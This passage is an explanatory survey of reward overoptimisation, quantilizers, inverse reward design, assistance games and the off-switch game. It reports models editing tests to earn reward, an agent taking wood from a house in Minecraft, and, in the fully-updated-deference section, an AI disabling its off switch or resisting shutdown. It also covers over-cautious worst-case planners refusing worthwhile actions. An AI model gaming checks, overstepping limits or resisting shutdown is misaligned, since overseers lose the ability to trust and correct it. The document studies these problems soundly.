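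An answer's score is its true quality plus an error. If a model writes many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer is probably good, but its score is probably also too high. For example, if quality and error are independent and both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the best of 10 answers scores about 2.2 on average and the best of 1,000 about 4.6. Half of each figure is error, so the error grows from 1.1 to 2.3. True quality grows by the same amount, so the search is still worth doing.

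Rare, large errors are more harmful. Suppose the reward is exactly right except for one trick, such as a phrase that always earns 10 points. One in 1,000 ordinary answers contains the trick, and these answers are actually worth 0, the same as an average answer. The quality of the rest follows the bell curve.

| Answers searched | Chance that one contains the trick | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality |
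|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 10 | 0 |

The score rises with each row of the table, but quality rises only at first, then falls back to where it began. This is overoptimisation, and it happens here even though the reward scores 999 in 1,000 answers correctly and has an average error of only 0.01 points.

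A low error on training or test data therefore does not guarantee low regret after optimisation. The average error depends on how often mistakes occur in ordinary answers, and a strong search changes how often they occur in the answers it selects. With 10,000 answers to choose from, the model could have delivered one with a quality of about 3.9, but it delivers the trick. To rule this out by testing on ordinary answers, we would need to allow less error as the search got stronger.

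### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured such curves at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their rewards came from comparisons between answers, not from demonstrations. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on most of these labels. Gao and colleagues then optimised language models against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

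They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the language model had moved from its starting point. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average over the new model's answers of log(new probability / original probability)

Choosing the best of n answers gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for 10 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these two formulas:

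- best of n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly it turns into a loss. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the distance from the start at which the whole gain disappears is about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

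Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started with better answers, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a proxy may learn to score longer answers higher at any length, and the search then goes beyond the lengths for which this was true. Normally distributed noise can't explain the fall by itself, because it would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy's but never decrease.

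Their formula also gives an estimate of what refitting is worth. If the developers cover the same total distance in k rounds and train a new proxy for each round, the final gold score increases by

βd log k

This assumes that α and β are the same in every round and that the distances can be summed. Under those assumptions, refitting helps most when β is large, because it delays the fall. It does not recover the part of the gain lost to ordinary noise.

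The gold model makes exact measurement possible. But people sometimes prefer an answer that only appears to do what they want, and an experiment that treats the labels as the truth can't detect this source of error.

Later work found similar curves for direct alignment methods, which train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits how often GPT-4 prefers these models' answers. Correcting for length during training did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. The 2026 experiment with Qwen adds a case where the reward was learned from demonstrations, but it compared only a few finished models and did not trace a whole curve.

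### The KL penalty

Developers often limit optimisation by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

average score − λ × KL divergence from the original model

The number λ sets the price of moving away. As Cai and colleagues note, the best policy under this objective has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(score / λ)

This is the maximum entropy model of the taxi drivers, with the original language model as its starting point. The exponential makes it sensitive to large errors. In the example with the trick, the results are:

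| λ | Share of answers with the trick | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.44 |
| 1 | 93% | 0.07 |

Choosing the best of 100 answers gave 2.3, which is far better than even the best of these settings. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a trick that adds 10 points does no more harm than one that adds 6. A model trained under a KL penalty responds to the size of the score, and a gain of 10 points is enough to outweigh a large penalty.

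*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when errors in the learned reward are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model, while giving answers no better than that model's. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

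Suppose the chance that an ordinary answer scores above t is 1/t². Answers that score above a million then occur once in 10^12. A model that produces one of them in every 10,000 answers, and otherwise behaves as before, adds at least 100 points to its average score. The KL divergence is roughly

0.0001 × log(10^−4 / 10^−12) ≈ 0.002

If one in 10 million of the model's answers scores above a billion, the average score rises by the same 100 points at an even lower KL divergence. But if the scores were not heavy-tailed, and the chance of a score above t were e^−t, the first change would require a KL divergence of about 100.

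Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the penalty enough can raise the average quality to any level. In the two open reward models they examined, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search found high-scoring strings of tokens, but the language model was so unlikely to produce them that using the best one in 1 per cent of answers would take a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They doubt that real errors are independent of quality and warn that future rewards may have heavier tails.

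A reward with an upper limit rules out the catastrophic failure that heavy-tailed rewards can cause. Wiliński and colleagues used such a reward, log D, along with a KL penalty (λ = 0.01). The model's outputs still grew longer, because a model can overoptimise a reward without ever finding an extremely high score.

The penalty can also fail when the bad behaviour is already fairly common in the original model. Damani and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic problems in which it had to return a solution and a file of tests. It could earn the reward by editing the tests instead of solving the problem, and one demonstration in ten did this. After reinforcement learning with the flawed tests as the reward, the model cheated in more than 96 per cent of answers, whether λ was 0, 0.001 or 0.01. If the original model cheats in one answer in ten, cheating every time requires a KL divergence of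 at most about log 10 = 2.3. Even at the highest λ, the penalty is then only about 0.023 points, while a passing answer earns 1 point.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a different limit in a paper announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). The announcement describes a machine that must make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative to such a maximiser is a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution of actions that people consider reasonably safe, such as the trades human traders make. It ranks these actions by score, keeps the top fraction q and picks one at random, in proportion to its base probability.

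A quantilizer comes with a guarantee that does not depend on what the score leaves out. Keeping a fraction q of the base distribution multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/q and sets the others to zero. If every action has some hidden cost, which is never negative, then

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

If one ordinary trade in a million would cause a crash, a quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1 per cent of trades causes a crash at most once in 10,000 trades on average. This limit holds even if nobody knows which trades are dangerous. It doesn't apply to a maximiser, which may choose the most dangerous trade every time.

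With the 10-point trick, a quantilizer that keeps the top 10 per cent of answers uses the trick 1 per cent of the time and reaches an average quality of 1.7. With the top 1 per cent, it uses the trick 10 per cent of the time and reaches 2.4. With the top 0.1 per cent, every answer contains the trick and the average quality is 0. Reducing q, the fraction kept, therefore raises average quality only up to a point, as increasing n does for best-of-n.

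Best-of-n sampling has a guarantee similar to a quantilizer's. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the n candidates, and the chance of that is at most n times its original probability. The expected hidden harm is therefore at most n times that of a single sampled answer, which is also the limit for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. For a developer who picks the best of 16 answers, the limit is 16 times.

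Both guarantees are only as good as the base distribution. If one in 100 actions drawn from it is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might choose only disastrous actions. The guarantees also weaken over a series of choices. A machine that picks from the top tenth at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10^10 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Ranking whole plans once avoids this multiplication, but the machine then has to stay close to plans that people might have made.

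Taylor and colleagues list this among approaches to mild optimisation, which means designing systems that pursue a goal without trying too hard. Satisficing has the same aim but does not weigh plans by how common they are.

### Do today's language models go to extremes?

Some people who work on alignment argue that current language models rarely show edge instantiation. A model that learned from human writing and samples its answers already behaves somewhat like a quantilizer whose base distribution is that writing. Its ordinary answers may be wrong or dull, but they are seldom strange outputs that maximise some objective.

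Damani and colleagues' experiments support part of this view. On the arithmetic task, the model rarely edited the tests when it had only been fine-tuned on demonstrations, but it cheated almost every time after reinforcement learning on the flawed tests. The effect was milder in story writing. A model trained to win a language-model judge's approval gave more than half its stories an ominous tone, compared with 10 per cent of human stories. About 30 per cent of its stories were overwritten, a fault almost absent from the other models' stories.

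IRL produced neither of these rewards. Programmers wrote the tests, and the story judge was a language model that compared pairs of stories. The experiments therefore show what reinforcement learning can do to a language model when its reward is flawed, but they don't measure how often rewards learned from demonstrations have such flaws. The 96 per cent figure comes from a small model on a task that invites cheating, so it is not an estimate for the agents that people use.

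Agents can find unwanted solutions without extra training. In an online discussion, one participant pointed to a Claude model that was asked to collect wood in Minecraft and took it from somebody's house. Others thought the model might not have recognised that the blocks were part of a house. The argument that language models stay close to normal behaviour is strongest for single answers, which resemble their training text. It is weaker for agents that act over many steps and are rewarded for the outcome, because they can reach situations that the text rarely describes.

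When Damani and colleagues added a refitted discriminator on the arithmetic task, cheating rose briefly around training step 30, then fell to about 1 per cent. The share of problems the model solved without cheating rose from 20 to 60 per cent. They suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator could use it to identify the model's answers. The improvement depended on the demonstrators having faced the same kind of problem and mostly solved it honestly. If they had all edited the tests, the discriminator would have rewarded cheating, and if they had never met the problem, it would have had no honest solutions to compare with.

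## The unseen lava: a robot that stays uncertain about its reward

A demonstrator can't show a machine how to handle a problem that neither has met, and a programmer who writes a reward by hand has the same limitation. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer called Alice who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects it to encounter only lawns and dirt paths, so her reward covers grass, dirt and the target. The robot later comes across lava, which her reward doesn't penalise, and the shortest route runs through it.

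A robot that takes the reward literally will drive into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it should instead treat the reward as evidence of what Alice wants, and take into account the places she had in mind when she wrote it. They use the term "inverse reward design" for working back from the written reward to the true one.

### What a written reward is evidence of

The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour, by their own standards, in the training environment:

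P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the value, under the true reward, of the robot's behaviour in training when it follows the written reward. A larger β means a more reliable designer.

Suppose the training environment has one route over dirt and one over grass, and Alice could write a reward that favours either. If she dislikes grass, the true value to her is 3 points for the dirt route and 1 for the grass route. If she likes grass, the values are reversed. With β = 1, the chance that she would write a reward favouring dirt is e³/(e³ + e¹), or 88 per cent, if she dislikes grass, and 12 per cent if she likes it. A robot that initially considered both preferences equally likely can therefore be 88 per cent sure that she dislikes grass after seeing a reward that favours dirt.

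The same calculation leaves the robot's probabilities for lava's value unchanged. Neither training route crosses lava, so its value doesn't affect the value of either route. Alice would therefore have been just as likely to write this reward whether lava was worth −10, 0 or +10 points to her. Her reward gives lava no points, but that isn't evidence that she thinks it's harmless.

The result is a posterior, a probability for every reward that Alice might have meant. Calculating it exactly would require the robot to plan for every reward she could have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. One approximation treats the problem as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out what it would do in training under the written reward, treats this behaviour as a set of demonstrations, and applies the maximum entropy method that Ziebart and colleagues used to model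 taxi drivers. The number of demonstrations increases with the designer's reliability.

### Crossing or going round

Suppose that crossing the lava saves the robot 4 points of travel, and that it still gives equal probability to lava being worth −10, 0 and +10. If going round counts as zero, the two plans compare like this:

| Plan | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
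| Cross | −6 | 4 | 14 | 4 |
| Go round | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A planner that maximises average reward crosses the lava, as it would if it were certain that lava was worth 0, so keeping the whole posterior has made no difference to its behaviour. A worst-case planner goes round, because in the worst case crossing scores −6 and going round scores 0.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sampled rewards from the posterior and planned for the worst case, which they calculated either for a whole route or separately for each square. Suppose the sample contains only two rewards. One gives lava −10 and swamp +10, and the other swaps these values. A route across one square of each totals 0 under both rewards, so its whole-route worst case is 0. Taking the worst value for each square separately gives −20. The per-square version avoided lava much more reliably. It needs only one sampled reward that gives lava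 a low value, whereas the whole-route version may need a single reward that gives every unfamiliar terrain a low value.

A worst-case planner also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to one candidate reward can change which candidate looks worst without changing which route is best under that reward. The best reference in these tests was the average of what the robot would have encountered in training. A robot using it tends to match its training behaviour when in doubt, much as Abbeel and Ng's learner matched the demonstrator.

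### The Lavaland experiments

The team tested the method in simulated grids called Lavaland. The training grids were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test grids had 5 per cent lava. The team compared the method with a robot that maximised the written reward literally, and measured the share of runs in which each robot entered lava.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for lava that was always zero in training. In another version, it had two sensors whose readings matched on every terrain in training. In the test, one sensor classified lava as the target and the other classified it as grass. The literal robot could head for the lava if its reward relied on the wrong sensor. The robot using inverse reward design took into account that either sensor would have worked equally well in training, so it went to the target that both sensors identified. In both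 versions, it entered lava much less often than the literal robot.

The other two versions were harder because the robot had no feature for lava. It received 50 numbers for each square, whose distribution depended on the terrain. In one version, the designer fitted a reward directly to these numbers, using 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, and the robot again mostly avoided lava. In the other, a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, and all the methods did much worse. The classifier had no category for lava, so it was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target, which left the planner with little sign that anything was unusual.

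People may also find it easier to write rewards for a robot that interprets them this way. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reports a study in which 30 people adjusted sliders until a simulated robot followed a given path. They set either one reward for all five grids or a separate reward for each, and the program combined the separate rewards into one posterior. Separate rewards took less time to design and led to lower regret on 100 new grids. Participants rated them 5.49 for ease of use, compared with 2.35 for the single reward. The robot maximised the average of the posterior, so the gain came from combining the evidence and not from caution.

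### The price of caution

A worst-case planner avoids whatever it doesn't recognise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava.

Planning for the worst case makes the robot more cautious as the number of unfamiliar things rises. Suppose a delivery is worth 30 points, but the street has four features that the robot has never seen, each independently worth −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability. The worst case is 30 − 40 = −10, so the robot refuses. But the delivery would lose points only if all four features were bad, which has a probability of 1 in 81. It would gain points in 94 per cent of cases, and on average it is worth 30. If every street had four such features, the robot would never make a delivery like this one. Conservative concepts have the same drawback.

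The robot's caution also depends on which rewards it considers. If Lavaland described terrain only by its red, green and blue values, a weighted sum of those values probably couldn't express Alice's preferences. The true reward would then be missing from the posterior, and even the worst of the remaining rewards might not penalise danger enough for the robot to avoid it.

### Assistance games

In an assistance game, Alice stays and acts alongside the robot instead of writing her reward and leaving. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows at the start what it depends on. If the human wants coffee, both are rewarded when the human gets coffee. The robot isn't rewarded for getting coffee for itself, as it might be if it simply adopted the reward it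 had inferred.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator acts as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting this way can be a poor strategy for a human with a robot helper, because a less efficient action that teaches the robot more may lead to a better outcome.

Suppose a robot watches a cook who wants to make either a soup, which needs only tomatoes, or a salad, which needs tomatoes and lettuce. The robot initially thinks both dishes are equally likely. A cook making a salad alone is equally likely to pick either ingredient first, so if the robot sees the cook pick tomatoes, the probability of soup rises to two thirds. But a cook who wants the robot's help with a salad would pick the lettuce first, because only the salad needs it. If the robot knows this, it can be certain that a cook who picks tomatoes wants soup, and it can start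 on the soup at once.

The cook's action was the same in both cases. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what the robot learns depends on the human's whole strategy as well as the action it sees. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compared the two approaches on a simulated cooking task and found that a robot learned faster and was more useful when the human signalled this way.

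The advantage disappears if the robot misreads the signals. A cook who doesn't know the convention and picks tomatoes first for a salad will get soup. Hadfield-Menell shows that, in a related game, treating actions purely as messages can give the best possible results, but can do arbitrarily badly if the human and robot use different codes. This is another form of the problem of misspecified demonstrators.

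### The off-switch game

Uncertainty about the reward can also give a robot a reason to let people stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues give a robot three choices. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the human and 0.4 to it being worth −20, and the human knows which is true.

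| Choice | Action is worth +10 | Action is worth −20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the human stops the action only when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, meaning they always make the right decision, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or do harm.

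The robot benefits from waiting for the human's decision only if it treats that decision as information about what the action is worth. If the switch were instead hit by lightning, with the same probability whatever the action was worth, the robot would do at least as well by immediately acting or switching itself off, whichever it expected to be better.

The advantage of waiting can be very small. Suppose the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Waiting for a perfectly informed human adds less than 0.01 points to the expected result, so even a slight delay could lose more points than waiting adds.

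People also make mistakes. If the human in the table decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 14e, which is still better than switching off unless the human is wrong more than 43 per cent of the time. But if the robot is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 8.5 and waiting 9.5 − 10.5e, so the robot should act if the human is wrong more than about 10 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

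For a robot whose belief is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive a general formula:

advantage of waiting = σ² × S − |μ| × C

S measures how sharply the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its true value, and C is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if those corrections were random. Waiting is better when the robot is uncertain enough, and the human discerning enough, to make the first term larger than the second. If the robot is completely certain, it should wait only for a human who never makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that estimates the human's preferences from what the human communicates. If the human is fallible, that robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

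Designers can't solve this by making robots as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots produced the most value when their uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made them more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when they had more actions to choose from. A robot that knows almost nothing about what people want can't tell which actions are worth proposing.

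### Fully updated deference

In the game, the robot can learn the action's value only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn the value itself and then decide. Suppose it could learn the true value without losing any reward. It would act only when the action was good and earn 6 on average, the same as if it waited for a human who never made mistakes. If the human is wrong one time in twenty, waiting earns only 5.3 on average, so the robot does better by disabling the switch.

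Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. It describes an AI that considers three possible goals equally likely and begins to pursue one of them. When its programmers reach for the off switch, it concludes that this goal was wrong and that one of the other two must be right. To put numbers on its options, suppose a perfect result under the true goal is worth 100:

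| Option | Result under the true goal |
|---|---|
| Compromise between the two remaining goals | 50 |
| Shut down and leave people to pursue the true goal | 60 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn which goal is true, then pursue it | 100 |

If the AI had only the first two options, it would shut down, even though it could pursue either goal better than people could. The third option removes its reason to defer, even before it has learned anything more, because an AI that can foresee its later success has a reason to resist shutdown now.

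This does no harm if the true goal is among those the AI considers. But suppose an action is really worth −20, and every reward the AI considers possible puts it at +10. Because the AI gave the true reward a probability of zero at the start, no evidence can raise it. When somebody presses the switch, the AI can only conclude that they are mistaken. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) caricatures this as an AI that is sure people want a universe full of paperclips and is uncertain only about the colour. It fights people who try to shut it down, but asks for their favourite colour and makes the paperclips to match.

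Making the AI believe that it can't learn the true goal by watching people wouldn't fix this, according to Arbital, because it would also remove the AI's reason to defer to them. The AI has reason to shut down for people only if their actions tend to serve the true goal, and in that case it can learn about the goal from those actions. If the AI can never resolve some of its uncertainty, it will eventually average over the remaining possible goals and pursue that average as a fixed goal.

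### Russell's reply

Stuart Russell answered the objection in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky that Astral Codex Ten published. He argued that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal zero probability. He recommended starting the AI with a weak prior that rules out very little, so that it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing while there was more to learn.

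Russell also argues that a small error in the AI's goal need not be disastrous. If maximising a slightly wrong goal still gives people 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, they are probably far better off than without the AI's help. Staying switched on to observe is also an action. Unless that action is guaranteed to be harmless, for instance because the AI isn't blocking a railway line, the off-switch argument applies to it too, and the AI should announce that it plans to stay on and let people object.

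Yudkowsky replies that the AI can stop deferring while it is still uncertain. It stops learning when the drawbacks of gathering more information outweigh the benefits, and then maximises the average of the remaining goals. He expects that average to be far from human values under any learning rule people currently know how to write. He accepts that such a rule could be much simpler than a full description of human values. But if the rule contains an error, he sees no reason why the AI would let anyone correct it.

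Both arguments follow from their assumptions, so much depends on how good a prior and learning rule people can write. Russell's 99.9 per cent describes the result after the AI has maximised its goal. That is much harder to achieve than a goal that is 99.9 per cent accurate on ordinary cases, as the 10-point trick showed. An off switch is most valuable as protection against errors the designers haven't noticed, and the same errors may lead the AI to ignore it.

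### Asking about ambiguous cases

A robot could also ask about lava before reaching it. In their 2016 paper, Taylor and colleagues call this problem inductive ambiguity identification. A machine should detect when its training data leave the right answer open, and consult people about those cases. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the no-free-lunch theorem about Nora's preferences, calls a related approach concept extrapolation. The machine looks for different goals that fit its training equally well. When those goals conflict in a new situation, it does something acceptable under all of them or asks which one people meant. In Hibbard's photographs, for example, smiling and being happy go together, but a machine that can wire a face into a permanent smile could produce the smile without the happiness.

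Some possible goal will always conflict with the others. In Yudkowsky's count of concepts, exactly half of those that fit the labelled photographs include any given new image, and half exclude it. A machine that asked whenever two concepts conflicted would ask about every new image, so it needs a way to decide which conflicts matter.

One way is to ask only when the answer could change what the robot does. In the lava example, a robot that learns the answer goes round if lava is worth −10 and crosses otherwise. Its average result is (0 + 4 + 14)/3 = 6, compared with 4 for crossing without asking, so the answer is worth up to 2 points. If lava could be worth only −1, 0 or +1, the robot would be just as unsure which value was true, but it would cross in every case, so it would gain nothing by asking.

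*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model assistant that stays uncertain about what its user wants. It lists possible interpretations of a request, predicts how the user would answer a question under each, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden on the user. On a household planning task, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a finished answer, it often answered without asking first. A language model simulated the users in these tests, so they don't show how well the assistant predicts real people's replies.

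### A house-building assistant in Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in tiny worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) moved to the block-building game Minecraft. A human builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. The building space is 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, which allows more than 10^400 different goals. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose one for each wrong change.

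A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict the hidden plan and the human's next actions, and used these predictions to search through possible moves. They trained it with a simulated human that combined planning with imitation of five real players.

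The table gives results with the simulated human on houses the assistant had not seen in training. The autocomplete assistant predicts the human's next action and does it, and the fine-tuned one also copies an expert helper.

| Assistant | Human's building actions | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned on an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
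| Assistance game | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players rated the assistance-game version 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned version and 4.0 for a human expert. The assistance-game version also learned from corrections. When it built walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own correct blocks, which made learning easier. They warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant may gain by stopping the human from building. An assistant that shares the human's reward gains nothing by taking over work that the human would have done just as well.

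These results answer the worry that assistance games are too hard to compute for realistic numbers of goals. They don't test the objection about fully updated deference, because the training and test houses came from the same collection and the assistant knew exactly how the plan determined the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models the same way, with chat messages as the actions and a written description of the user's task as the hidden goal.

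Such an assistant would need to detect its own uncertainty, and larger models don't reliably do this. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) measured how confident language models were when they settled on what a user wanted. On a set of command-line tasks, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters was confident but wrong in 4.8 per cent of cases. One with 397 billion parameters was better at identifying the right task, but was confident and wrong in 17.9 per cent of cases. An assistant that asks only when unsure would not have asked in those cases.
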